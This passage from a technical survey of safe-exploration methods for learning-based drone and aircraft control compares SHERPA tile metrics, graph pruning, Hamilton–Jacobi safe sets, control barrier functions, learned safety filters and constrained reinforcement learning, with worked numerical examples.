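However, the average is a questionable choice for a safety rule. A command that could end in any of five tiles, one suspect and four safe, scores −200,000. A command that could end in any of 20 tiles, one suspect and 19 safe, scores −50,000. The controller would therefore choose the second command, which is less predictable, although both could end in a suspect tile. A worst-case rule would rate them equally.

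The *proximity metric* ignores warnings and measures how close a command would keep the aircraft to states it has already visited. If τ and τ′ are the positions of two tiles in the grid, counted in tiles along each variable, the distance between them is

dist = √( Σ (ρᵢ(τᵢ − τᵢ′))² ),

where ρᵢ is a weight for variable i. The proximity of a single tile is minus its distance to the nearest visited tile. For a set of tiles C with central tile c,

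prox(C) = prox(c) − η · (distance from c to the furthest tile in C).

The last term lowers the score of commands with uncertain results. In the room, the weights are 5 for each position coordinate, 2 for speed and 1 for heading and pitch, and η is 0.3. Mannucci and colleagues give higher weights to variables that are harder to control. Since the metric does not account for danger, the controller needs a separate check to reject commands that might end in a fatal state.

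A small example shows how the two metrics differ. The quadrotor is in the middle of a position tile, flying at about 0.5 m/s, and its present tile is the nearest visited one. One candidate flies straight for three steps and ends two tiles ahead. The other turns left for three steps and ends one tile ahead and one to the left, with the heading changed by three to five tiles. (This leaves out the extra tiles from rounding.) The proximity scores are

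straight: −√((5·2)²) = −10,

left turn: −√((5·1)² + (5·1)² + (1·4)²) − 0.3·1 ≈ −8.4.

| Situation | Metric | Fly straight | Turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile two ahead suspect, the others safe | Operative | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| | Proximity | −10 | −8.4 |
| All these tiles safe | Operative | 0 | 0 |
| | Proximity | −10 | −8.4 |

When danger may lie ahead, both metrics rank the turn higher. Where everything nearby is safe, the operative metric lets the controller fly on and explore, but the proximity metric still ranks the turn higher because it keeps the quadrotor closer to where it has been.

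### Results for the quadrotor and the aircraft

Mannucci and colleagues compared both metrics with a controller that chose actions at random. A complete flight was 300 steps of 0.5 seconds for the quadrotor and 600 steps of 0.1 seconds for the aircraft. The elevator's true effect varied from flight to flight within its 5% range. The controller could set the elevator only to −4°, −2°, 2° or 4°, so it could not choose neutral.

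| Task | Method | Flights completed | Shortest flight (steps) | Mean duration (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Operative metric | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| | Proximity metric | 44% | 34 | 161 |
| | Random actions | not reported | not reported | 19.3 |
| Aircraft | Operative metric | 15.7% | 58 | 154 |
| | Proximity metric | 22% | 129 | 350 |
| | Random actions | not reported | not reported | 60 |

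With the operative metric, the quadrotor at first kept its speed constant and moved around the room by turning. It began to pitch forward and backward once it had explored the central area.

The walls were also the edges of the grid, which probably helped. In the fastest speed tile, the quadrotor can advance up to two tiles per graph step, so the controller discards any command to fly straight at a wall from less than 3 m away, before the warning at 2.5 m. The quadrotor would not have this extra protection against an obstacle in the middle of the room. But the choice of metric also mattered, because the controller completed fewer than half its flights when it used the proximity metric with the same graph.

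The quadrotor's behaviour with the proximity metric depended on what it did first. If it made a full turn early on, it kept circling for the rest of the flight, which was safe but stopped exploration. Otherwise, the controller pitched back to slow down, let the quadrotor drift towards a wall, then pitched back again. The quadrotor crashed if it was still too fast, but if it reversed in time, the controller kept repeating the same back-and-forth manoeuvre. The metric rewards familiar states, so once a manoeuvre works, the controller tends to repeat it rather than try others.

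The same tendency made the aircraft keep descending. After a slight descent, the controller held the flight path almost constant because it was familiar and because new altitudes just below visited ones scored better than a change of direction. A typical failed flight reached the edge of the region marked as safe after about 27 seconds. In a successful flight, the controller alternated between level flight and slight climbs and descents of at most 1°, but explored little.

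With the operative metric, the cause was the short prediction horizon. A steady 1° descent uses up the 80 ft margin in about 15 seconds, but in half a second it loses only 2.6 ft, less than half an altitude tile. By the time the limit was close, the controller had little influence over the altitude in the next half second, because the strongest nose-up and nose-down commands produce altitudes that differ by only about 0.3 ft at the end of that time.

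As the aircraft approached the limit, the controller first had to discard the five-step commands and then the shorter ones. When none were left, it chose actions at random and soon lost the aircraft. Some of these flights may have been recoverable. In the graph, the aircraft can drop by one 6.4 ft tile per step, so even the three-step commands become unavailable about 19 ft before the limit. From a 2° descent, a steady nose-up deflection would level the aircraft in about one second and 8 ft of altitude. Random actions are very unlikely to include ten such commands in a row.

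The completion rates of 15.7% and 22% are only weak evidence that the proximity metric is better for the aircraft, because Mannucci and colleagues do not report the number of flights. With about 50 flights per metric, chance could easily explain the gap. The difference in mean duration is larger. If the means include completed flights, failed flights lasted about 280 steps with the proximity metric but only about 71 with the operative metric, which is not much longer than with random actions. Neither metric's results would be acceptable on a real aircraft.

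### OptiSHERPA

At the end of the 2016 paper, Mannucci and colleagues suggested combining the two metrics. OptiSHERPA, from their 2018 paper, uses a similar idea but works directly with predicted intervals instead of tiles. Pollack explains that OptiSHERPA scores a limited number of command sequences, including the one the learning controller proposes, and applies the first action of the best sequence. The warning determines which metric it uses.

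When there is no warning, OptiSHERPA uses a *distance metric*. For a known state xₚ and a predicted interval with midpoint m and half-width h, the distance is

d = ‖(xₚ − m) ⊙ v‖ + ρ‖h ⊙ v‖.

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, v contains a weight for each state variable, and ρ is a number below 1. As in the proximity metric, the first term measures how far the aircraft would be from a known state, and the second penalises uncertainty. OptiSHERPA adds these distances over every predicted step, not just the last, and chooses the sequence with the smallest total.

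When there is a warning, OptiSHERPA uses an *evasion metric*. The designer divides the state space into regions and gives the more dangerous ones higher weights. OptiSHERPA calculates how much of each predicted path overlaps each region, multiplies the overlaps by the weights and chooses the action sequence with the lowest total. Even if no sequence avoids the dangerous regions entirely, OptiSHERPA can still rank them by weighted overlap. The 2016 controller could not rank the candidates once it had discarded them all.

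Mannucci and colleagues tested OptiSHERPA on a simulated aircraft altitude control task and concluded that it can safely handle systems too complex for SHERPA. The test is important because both tile metrics had done badly at altitude control. But the best available sequence of actions may still end in a crash, so OptiSHERPA lacks SHERPA's guarantee. The distance metric could also allow a slow descent, because the nearest known state descends with the aircraft. The warning then has to come early enough for actions chosen by the evasion metric to stop the descent.

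OptiSHERPA still leaves many choices to the designer. For the three masses, Pollack gave every position and speed a weight of 20 because the springs link all the masses, although only the outermost one could hit a limit. He set ρ to 0.5. Suppose one mass has a predicted position between 0.05 and 0.15 m and a predicted speed between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s, and a known state has a position of 0.08 m and a speed of zero. The distance term is then 0.4 and the uncertainty term about 1.1, almost three quarters of the total. With these weights, a predictable command can therefore rank above one that would probably end closer to the known state.

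The learning controller is a feedback controller, so its later actions depend on exact future states, while the bounding model predicts only intervals. Pollack therefore evaluated the controller's proposal with one exact model, drawn at random from the bounding model's range, and assumed that the reference signal stayed constant. But OptiSHERPA evaluated its own random alternatives with the full bounding model. If the learning controller's path is a single line, its uncertainty term is zero, which gives its proposal an advantage unrelated to safety.

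### Graph pruning

*Safe Online Robust Exploration for Reinforcement Learning Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Mannucci, 2017) describes another approach, *graph pruning*, which also uses tiles but removes the dangerous ones before the flight. It starts with a grid covering a known operating envelope that contains no fatal states but may contain lead-to-fatal ones. In a graph, these appear as *sinks*, tiles with no remaining action that keeps the aircraft inside the envelope. The method removes every sink and every action that could lead to one. This may turn other tiles into sinks, so the method repeats the process until none are left.

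Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall. In each step, it can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves toward the wall by a number of tiles equal to its new speed. Distance 0 is the last tile before the wall.

| Distance | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kept | Removed in first pass | Removed in first pass |
| 1 | Kept | Kept | Removed in first pass |
| 2 | Kept | Kept | Removed in second pass |
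| 3 | Kept | Kept | Kept |

From distance 2 and speed 3, braking takes the vehicle to distance 0 and speed 2. This tile is still on the grid, so the first pass keeps the starting tile. But from distance 0 and speed 2, even braking takes the vehicle into the wall, so the first pass removes that tile. The vehicle then has no safe action left at distance 2 and speed 3, so the second pass removes that tile too.

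With an uncertain model, one action can lead to several tiles, and pruning has to remove the action if any of them is a sink. If the bounding model is right, the aircraft can stay within the remaining tiles indefinitely. In flight, the controller only has to check whether an action is still in the table for its current tile. Repeated pruning solves the short-horizon problem because it finds a slow descent however many steps the descent takes to become fatal. But the envelope must be known in advance, so pruning cannot account for a new obstacle discovered in flight.

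Pruning also requires tiles small enough to capture the effect of the controls. On the aircraft's grid, the strongest deflection changes the pitch rate by about 2.6° per second in one step, but a tile spans 7.2° per second. In the graph, the aircraft can therefore always stay in the same pitch-rate tile, as if the command had done nothing. If pruning is based on this worst case at every step, it could remove almost every tile, including those from which a real aircraft could easily recover.

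### Why later methods stopped using tiles

Smaller tiles would reduce this problem, but their number grows very quickly. A grid with N intervals for each of n state variables has Nⁿ tiles. The aircraft's grid has 25 intervals for each of four variables, or about 390,000 tiles. Making the tiles three times narrower along every variable would increase their number 81-fold, to about 32 million. Each extra variable with 25 intervals would multiply the number of tiles by 25.

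| State variables | Tiles with 25 intervals each | Storage at one byte per tile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 390,625 | 0.4 MB |
| 6 | 244 million | 244 MB |
| 8 | 153 billion | 153 GB |
| 12 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 60 million GB |

A model of an aircraft's full motion usually has at least 12 variables, for position, attitude, velocity and angular rates. The table counts only one label per tile, and the links between tiles need more storage. A 600-step flight visits at most 600 tiles, or 0.15% of the four-variable grid, so nearly all the labels have to come from warnings.

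Tiles of different sizes would use storage better, but Mannucci and colleagues point out that without an automatic way to refine them, the designer has to know beforehand where small tiles are needed. Some recent planners still use graphs but divide the state space adaptively as new data arrive. They also give each region a feedback controller, so the aircraft can correct errors as it moves between regions.

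Most later safety methods, including the predictive safety filter and model predictive shielding, predict continuous sets or paths instead. These two don't need a table of the whole state space during flight, and both have a recovery prepared for situations where the 2016 controller would have had to act at random.

Learned models have also replaced fixed bounds, which Pollack notes make a controller very conservative. As a recent example, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER as a way to keep learning safely outside the simulator. SOOPER uses a probabilistic model of the dynamics to look for promising actions and returns to a cautious policy when necessary. Wendl and colleagues prove that the method stays safe throughout learning. But the cautious policy has to come from a simulator or existing data, so SOOPER relies on the kind of prior knowledge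 that SHERPA and the tile metrics tried to do without.

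## Enlarging the safe region as data accumulate

If the bounds on the dynamics are fixed, a controller must be as cautious about braking after an hour of flying as it was at take-off. Several methods therefore update the bounds during the flight. The designer starts with a wide bound on whatever the model leaves out, and a program computes the region in which the aircraft can stay safe for every value within that bound. The learning controller flies inside this region and records how the aircraft moves. The data usually support a narrower bound, which certifies a larger region, and the process repeats.

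The data come only from the old region. If the new bound is too narrow outside it, the program may certify states from which the aircraft cannot recover. The methods need protection against this, which matters at least as much as how fast the region grows.

### The safety value function

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, treat safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the aircraft away from fatal states, and a *disturbance*, which stands for all the forces missing from the model, tries to push it into them. Let l(x) be a number that is negative if the state x is fatal and zero or positive otherwise, such as the height above the floor. The *safety value function* is the lowest value of l that the aircraft will ever reach from x if both sides play as well as they can:

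V(x) = min over disturbances, max over commands, of the lowest l(x(t)) for t ≥ 0.

The disturbance may depend on current and past commands but not on future ones. The *Hamilton–Jacobi safe set* contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0. It is the largest region in which the controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, as long as the disturbance stays within its bound.

To find V, a program works backwards from a final time T on a grid of states. It starts with V(x, T) = l(x) and solves

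min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) } = 0.

Here f is the rate of change of the state under the command u and the disturbance d. The first term ensures that V never exceeds l, because the lowest value of l along a flight cannot be higher than its current value. The second term lets V change only as the best command and the worst disturbance allow. The program extends the time span until V stops changing inside the safe set. During the flight, the controller then only has to look V up in a table.

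While V is positive, the learning controller may issue any command. When V falls to zero, a safety controller takes over and issues the command that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance. A smaller correction would be enough if the disturbance bound were right, but Fisac and colleagues prefer the strongest one because the bound may be wrong.

### A descent towards the floor

Suppose a drone can accelerate upwards at 4 m/s² after overcoming gravity, and a disturbance of up to D pushes it down. The only danger is the floor, so l is the altitude z. For a drone sinking at speed v, the best command is full thrust, which gives

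V = z − v²/(2(4 − D)).

| Disturbance bound D (m/s²) | Distance to stop from 2 m/s (m) | V at an altitude of 0.8 m, sinking at 2 m/s (m) | Highest safe sinking speed at 0.5 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

If data reduce the bound from 2 to 1 m/s², the drone needs 0.67 m to stop instead of 1.0 m, so sinking at 2 m/s at a height of 0.8 m becomes safe. The first reductions help most. Lowering the bound from 3 to 2 m/s² shortens the stopping distance by 1 m, compared with only 0.17 m for lowering it from 1 to 0.

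A narrower range does not always shorten the stopping distance, which depends only on the range's unfavourable end. If the data show that the downward push on the drone is always between 0.6 and 1.0 m/s², the range is one fifth as wide as ±1 m/s², but the drone still needs 0.67 m to stop.

In the same example, if the controller uses a bound of 1 m/s² but the true push is 2 m/s², it doesn't apply full thrust until the drone is 0.67 m above the floor, and the drone hits it at about 1.2 m/s.

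### Checking the bound during flight

*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, the 2014 paper from the same group, sets the bound at two standard deviations either side of the mean of its Gaussian process model. Fisac and colleagues use the 95% interval. As in the canyon flights, the measured disturbance is the model's prediction error.

The safety controller can keep the aircraft inside the region V ≥ α, for any α of zero or more, as long as the bound is right along that region's edge, even if it is wrong elsewhere. Suppose the air pushes the drone down harder than the bound of 1 m/s² allows, but only within 0.3 m of the floor. The edge of the full safe set includes states below 0.3 m, so the usual guarantee fails. But if the safety controller intervenes at V = 0.4 m, every state along the edge is at least 0.4 m up, where the bound is right. A drone sinking at 2 m/s then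 has to start braking at 1.07 m instead of 0.67 m, but it never gets low enough to meet the stronger push.

Nobody knows in advance where the bound fails, so the controller has to infer this from flight data. Akametalu and colleagues define a *reliability margin* that is 1 when the measured disturbance is in the middle of the bound, 0 at its edge and negative outside it. If the margin falls to a chosen threshold, the controller raises its intervention level to the current value of V. With a bound of ±1 m/s² and the threshold of 0.1 used in their flights, this happens when the measured disturbance reaches 0.9 m/s². The trusted region shrinks to the states at least as safe as the current one and stays that small until the program has computed a new model. The aircraft remains safe if the bound holds along the edge of at least one region between the original safe set and the smaller one.

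Fisac and colleagues replace the margin with a probability. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts a mean disturbance of zero in some state, with a standard deviation of 0.51 m/s², so the 95% interval is ±1 m/s². A few new measurements then move the mean to 0.8 m/s² without changing the standard deviation. The probability that the true disturbance lies within ±1 m/s² drops from 95% to about 65%. If that is below the threshold the designer chose, the safety controller takes over, and the learning controller resumes control once the probability has recovered.

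This *local* check, which the flights used, covers only the present state. It implies that, with at least the calculated probability, V will not fall there, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft will stay safe for the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues also describe a *global* check, which calculates the probability that the bound holds along the whole edge of a suitable region. But the calculation is slow, and the available numerical methods can combine only about 25 points at once, which is very few for such an edge.

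Both checks are needed because recomputing V takes much longer than taking a measurement. Fisac and colleagues also keep the settings of the Gaussian process fixed between full updates. New measurements can shift its mean, but the width of its interval depends only on where the aircraft took them. If the disturbance is far more erratic than earlier data suggested, the interval does not widen until the next update.

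### Quadrotor flights

Both groups of flights used real quadrotors moving up and down in a room with a motion-capture system, while a separate controller kept them stable sideways. In the 2014 flights, the quadrotor followed a 60-second altitude path that deliberately went beyond the floor and ceiling limits. The first run used a wide bound on the disturbance and stayed safe. The second used a bound learned from the first, which was too narrow in places. Five seconds into the run, the measured disturbance approached the edge of the bound, and the controller shrank the trusted region. It did so several more times during the flight. The next model gave a safe set between the first two in size.

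Akametalu and colleagues then started with a bound ten times narrower than the original, so that the model was wrong everywhere. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With the check, the controller kept shrinking the region until the quadrotor reached the grid cell with the highest V, where it waited for a new model. The condition for the guarantee did not hold in this flight, so the flight's success shows only that retreating was a good response.

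In the first test by Fisac and colleagues, the learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so it commanded no thrust and the quadrotor fell. The safety controller, which assumed disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. After about 40 seconds, the learning controller began to climb towards its target, and by 60 seconds it roughly followed a path that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The quadrotor never crashed. The disturbance bound stayed fixed throughout, so this test supports the safe set and the takeover rule but not the method for learning bounds.

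A second test added the learned bound. After 10 seconds of flight, the program took about two seconds to compute a new safe set, which was too large because it was based on so little data. The online check then stopped the quadrotor several times from approaching the floor. A model based on 20 seconds of data gave a smaller set, though still larger than the original, and the check no longer had to intervene. The safe region therefore does not grow steadily, and the riskiest moment may come just after the first update.

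The third test used a lighter quadrotor with a bound of ±2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan on the floor. The quadrotor had to use some of its thrust to hold its position against the sideways airflow, and this disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. It hit the ground repeatedly without the online check, but with the check it turned back near the floor and stayed out of the affected area for the rest of the flight.

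This comparison is the best evidence for the online check, because the two flights differed only in whether the check was on. But the fan's effect grew gradually as the quadrotor descended, so the controller could detect it while there was still room to climb. A sudden gust just above the floor would leave no such room. The guarantee also depends on the disturbance being a fixed function of the state, but switching on a fan changes the disturbance at a given state. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process if conditions change slowly.

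All these models have only two or three state variables, such as altitude, vertical speed and rotor speed, which keeps the grid small. Some larger aircraft models split into smaller parts that a program can handle separately.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* avoids the grid. The designer proposes a smooth function h(x) that is zero or positive in a candidate safe region and negative outside it. For a model of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the function qualifies if in every state some available command u satisfies

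∂h/∂x · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x),

where γ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The aircraft may therefore move towards the edge of the region, but more slowly the closer it gets, and at the edge h may not fall at all. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of γh.)

For the sinking drone with D = 1 m/s², the expression for V can also serve as the barrier function: h = z − v²/6. With γ = 2 per second, the condition becomes a minimum for the upward acceleration the controller commands, before the disturbance:

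upward acceleration ≥ 1 + 3(1 − 2h/v).

| Altitude while sinking at 2 m/s (m) | Minimum upward acceleration with the barrier (m/s²) | Minimum under the Hamilton–Jacobi rule (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −3.0 | none |
| 2.0 | 0 | none |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | none |
| 0.67 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The barrier starts to limit the learning controller early and tightens gradually, whereas the Hamilton–Jacobi rule does not intervene until the last moment, when it applies full thrust. A larger γ would make the barrier act later.

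The condition is linear in the command, so a filter can quickly find the permitted command closest to the one the learning controller proposes. Finding h is the difficult part. If h ignores the thrust limit, the condition may require more thrust than the motors can deliver, and an overly cautious h certifies only a small part of the safe region.

### Growing a barrier-certified region

Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, combine a barrier function with a Gaussian process model of the unknown dynamics. They start with a small certified region and repeat five steps:

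```
find the state in the certified region where the model is least certain
plan a flight to that state
fly there, changing each command as little as the barrier condition allows
measure the dynamics there and update the model
enlarge the region as far as the barrier condition still holds
```

The program flies to the least certain state, where new data reduce the uncertainty most. The barrier condition includes the uncertainty as a penalty, so reducing the uncertainty can allow a larger safe region. The program stops when the region no longer grows.

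The condition has to hold at every state in the region, but a program can check only a finite number of points. Wang and colleagues cover the states between those points by using a limit on how fast the condition's margin can change. If the condition holds at one point with a margin of 0.6 and the margin can shrink by at most 3 per unit of distance, it also holds everywhere within 0.2 units. The program therefore needs to check more points where the margin is small.

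In the simulated test, the quadrotor was 40% heavier than its model assumed and flew in a constant wind that the model did not include. It had to stay within an ellipsoid 0.8 m wide and 1.2 m tall while flying up and down. The barrier function was

h = 1 − (x² + y²)/0.16 − (z + 0.8)²/0.36 − (ẋ² + ẏ²)/0.25 − μż².

Only μ could change during learning. It fell from 6.3 to 0.6, which raised the highest certified vertical speed, at the centre of the ellipsoid, from 0.40 to 1.29 m/s. The quadrotor never left the certified region. The program had to check more closely spaced points for downward speeds than for upward ones, perhaps because the rotors could not produce downward thrust.

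The safe region tripled in volume but grew along only one dimension, because Wang and colleagues fixed its shape and horizontal speed limits beforehand. The ellipsoid of allowed positions also stayed the same, so the quadrotor learned only how fast it could fly. The confidence level applies to each state separately, not to the whole region.

Barrier functions can also certify a larger safe region than *Lyapunov functions*, an older tool for proving stability. A Lyapunov function must keep falling as the system moves towards equilibrium, while a barrier function only requires the system to stay in the region. Wang and colleagues compare the two on a system with two state variables, using second-order polynomials for both. From their formulas, the barrier region is about 65% larger.

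### Learning from a single flight

If a drone loses part of a propeller, its earlier flight data may no longer apply, and there is no time to repeat the flight. *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers* (Verginis, Djeumou and Topcu, 2021) presents a method for such abrupt changes that uses only measurements from the current flight and needs no approximate model, not even of how strongly the controls act.

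The designer supplies limits on how fast the unknown dynamics can change from one state to another, instead of supplying a model. Suppose a control's effect can change by at most 2 for each m/s of speed, and measurements show that it is between 4 and 5 at 1 m/s and between 5 and 6 at 1.5 m/s. At 1.2 m/s, the first measurement allows 3.6 to 5.4 and the second 4.4 to 6.6, so the true value must lie between 4.4 and 5.4. Each new measurement can narrow the range.

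The safety controller uses a *reciprocal barrier*, such as 1/h, which grows without limit as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe set. The controller acts only in a band near the edge, where it computes a velocity that would take the aircraft away from the edge and then uses the estimated control effect to reach that velocity.

These assumptions are still demanding for a UAV (uncrewed aerial vehicle). The safe set of positions must be known, and the aircraft must start inside it. Its sensors must measure acceleration as well as position and velocity. The estimated control effect must become accurate enough before the aircraft reaches the edge of that set, although the first estimate is random because there are no data yet. A UAV damaged while flying fast near a wall may not have time to take enough measurements.

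The proof also shows that the commands stay finite, but it sets no fixed limit on them and does not show that the motors can deliver them. A drone sinking at 2 m/s from a height of 0.4 m would hit the floor even with full thrust and no disturbance. Verginis and colleagues tested the method in simulation, so these assumptions remain untested on a real aircraft with limited thrust.

### A filter that avoids uncertain states

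Barrier functions are hard to write by hand for complicated systems. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train the safety filter by reinforcement learning. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts with a definition of failure and some initial data. Its model is a group of neural networks, and the method treats the model as certain only where the networks' predictions largely agree.

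The filter learns entirely from runs simulated with this model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the simulated system is safe and the model's predictions are certain. If either condition fails, the run ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100, which equals the total discounted reward from an endless safe run. The filter therefore learns to avoid states from which the system would soon become unsafe or move beyond what the model can predict.

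For each state, the filter draws a flat boundary through the set of possible actions and permits only those on one side. If the learning controller proposes an action on the wrong side, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. Training also includes a small penalty for forbidding actions, because a filter that blocked nearly all of them would be useless even though it was safe.

Dyna-SAuR then trains the learning controller with the filter in place and collects new data from the real system or, in these tests, from the benchmark simulator. The new data make the model certain in more states, so the next filter can be less restrictive. Dyna-SAuR may forbid harmless states at first because they are unfamiliar, but unlike a fixed distance rule, it relaxes the restriction as the model improves.

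Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated benchmarks, with ten runs on each. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole while moving to a goal close to its physical limits. Walker uses a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six controls. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three other learning methods, and at most one failure per run on CartPole. It also performed better than the other safe methods on CartPole and about as well as the best of them on Walker. A method without a safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks but failed far more often.

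Neither benchmark contains an aircraft, but Walker is still a useful test of scale because it has far too many state variables for a grid. Dyna-SAuR stopped improving on Walker, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method does not yet expand the certain region efficiently when there are many state variables.

The failure counts also exclude any failures during the initial data collection. On a real drone, a pilot or an existing controller would have to gather those data safely. The filter is not proven safe for the real system either, because the networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

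### What each method knows about fatal states

| Method | Given about the dynamics | Given about fatal states | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | Bounding model | Kinds of failure and a warning signal | Simulations |
| Akametalu and colleagues; Fisac and colleagues | Approximate model and starting bound | Heights of floor and ceiling | Real quadrotors moving vertically |
| Wang and colleagues | Approximate model and small certified region | Ellipsoid of allowed positions | Simulated quadrotor |
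| Verginis and colleagues | Limits on how fast the dynamics can change | Set of safe positions | Simulations |
| Eisele and colleagues | Initial data | Rule for what counts as failure | Simulated CartPole and Walker |

Except for SHERPA, these methods learn how the aircraft moves but are given the constraint in advance. Their safe regions grow because the aircraft is found to brake or turn better than the assumed worst case, not because it discovers more free space. This suits a drone carrying an unknown payload in a measured room. In an unmapped building, a larger safe region computed from incorrect wall positions would be more dangerous than a small one.

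### Learning the constraint from measurements

Other exploration methods infer the constraint itself. They need a quantity that the aircraft can measure in safe states and that worsens gradually before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a drone's vibration must stay below 8 m/s², but the airspeeds that meet this limit are unknown. With a Gaussian process, the controller can predict the vibration at untried speeds and allow only those where even a pessimistic prediction, here three standard deviations above the mean, is below the limit. If the prediction for 8 m/s has a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.8, the pessimistic value is 7.4, so the controller allows that speed. If the prediction for 9 m/s has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the pessimistic value is 9.1, so the drone has to gather more data before flying at that speed.

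A continuity limit can replace the probability. Suppose vibration must stay within 8 m/s² and rises by at most 2 m/s² for each extra m/s of airspeed. A reading of 3 m/s² at 5 m/s then shows that every speed up to 7.5 m/s is safe. A reading of 5 at 7.5 m/s extends this to 9 m/s, and a reading of 7 at 9 m/s extends it to 9.5 m/s. The steps become shorter as the drone approaches the vibration limit. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash et al., 2019) uses continuity to keep exploration out of unsafe states. The guarantee is deterministic, but it holds only if the continuity limit is correct. A frame that resonates at 8.2 m/s could vibrate violently there even if the readings at 7.5 and 9 m/s are normal.

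For obstacles, the continuity limit comes from geometry, because the distance to the nearest wall cannot fall by more than one metre for each metre the drone moves. The controller still has to combine what it learns about the walls with the dynamics, for example by recomputing V each time the drone finds a new wall. In the flights by Fisac and colleagues, this computation took about two seconds with only two state variables. At 1.2 m/s, the quadrotor in the room would fly 2.4 m in that time, nearly its whole warning range, so it would need a way to stay safe until the new safe set was ready.

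## Limiting the probability or degree of harm

A worst-case safe set protects the aircraft only against disturbances within a fixed bound, and some disturbances have no bound. If the noise in each step follows a normal distribution, an arbitrarily large disturbance is possible at any time, and an aircraft that flies long enough will leave any bounded safe region. A bound wide enough to cover nearly every disturbance may rule out almost all useful flight. The designer then has to accept some risk and decide how to limit it.

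### Average, probability and tail

Suppose a drone makes 100 flights. In 95 of them nothing goes wrong and the cost is 0, and in the other five the drone is damaged at a cost of 10. The average cost is 0.5, the failure rate is 5%, and the average cost of the worst 5% of flights is 10. These numbers correspond to three kinds of limit on the cost C of a flight:

expected-cost limit: E[C] ≤ d

chance limit: Pr(every state during the flight is safe) ≥ 1 − δ

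tail limit: average of C over the worst fraction α of flights ≤ d

The average used in the tail limit is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. The table compares the 100 flights with two other sets of 100, counting any cost above zero as a failure.

| Outcome of 100 flights | Average cost | Failure rate | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 cost 0, 5 cost 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 10 |
| 50 cost 0, 50 cost 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
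| 95 cost 0, 5 cost 100 | 5 | 5% | 100 |

Under an expected-cost limit of 0.5, five damaged drones and fifty scratched ones are equally acceptable. A 5% limit on the probability of harm applies equally to a broken propeller and an injured bystander. A tail limit, which caps the average cost of the worst flights, does reflect severity, but that average depends on the fraction of flights chosen. For the set with five damaged drones, the average cost over the worst 10% of flights is only 5.

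An expected-cost limit can also limit the failure rate if every failure has a minimum cost. If each failure costs at least 10, an expected-cost limit of 0.5 allows at most 5% of flights to fail. To make failures rare, the designer has to set the limit far below the cost of a single failure.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost signal to the usual reward. The learning program maximises the reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated drone this way to fly through a forest of cylindrical obstacles. The drone has a sparse laser scanner with a 4 m range, and its policy issues velocity commands that a conventional controller carries out.

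At each step, the cost is 1 for a collision or a severe boundary violation, plus a smaller amount for flying too close to an obstacle. This amount grows from zero at a chosen safety distance to a maximum at contact. For example, with a safety distance of 1 m, passing an obstacle at 0.4 m adds 0.6 times a chosen weight to the cost. The program can therefore learn from near misses as well as crashes.

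The program has to keep the average cost per step, J_C, at or below a limit d. It combines this cost with the expected reward J_R in a single objective:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d).

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which sets how much reward the program should give up to avoid one unit of cost. After each round of training, the program compares the measured average cost C̄ with the limit and updates the multiplier:

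λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d)),

where η sets the size of the change. If the drone exceeds the limit, λ rises and the next policy is more cautious. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

For example, flying through a narrow gap might bring 3 more units of expected reward than the policy's average action, but also 2 more units of expected cost. With λ = 1, the net benefit is 3 − 1 × 2 = 1, so training makes the action more likely. With λ = 2, it is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, so training makes the action less likely.

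Zhang and colleagues started with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, and added their changes one at a time. Each flight took place in a 40 m by 40 m area and counted as a success if the drone reached its target without a collision.

| Method | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles | 300 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 83.6% | 69.5% | 60.9% |
| With a new network for the laser data | 86.7% | 70.3% | 66.4% |
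| With the cost limit as well | 96.9% | 90.6% | 86.7% |
| With gradually harder training as well | 96.9% | 95.3% | 94.5% |

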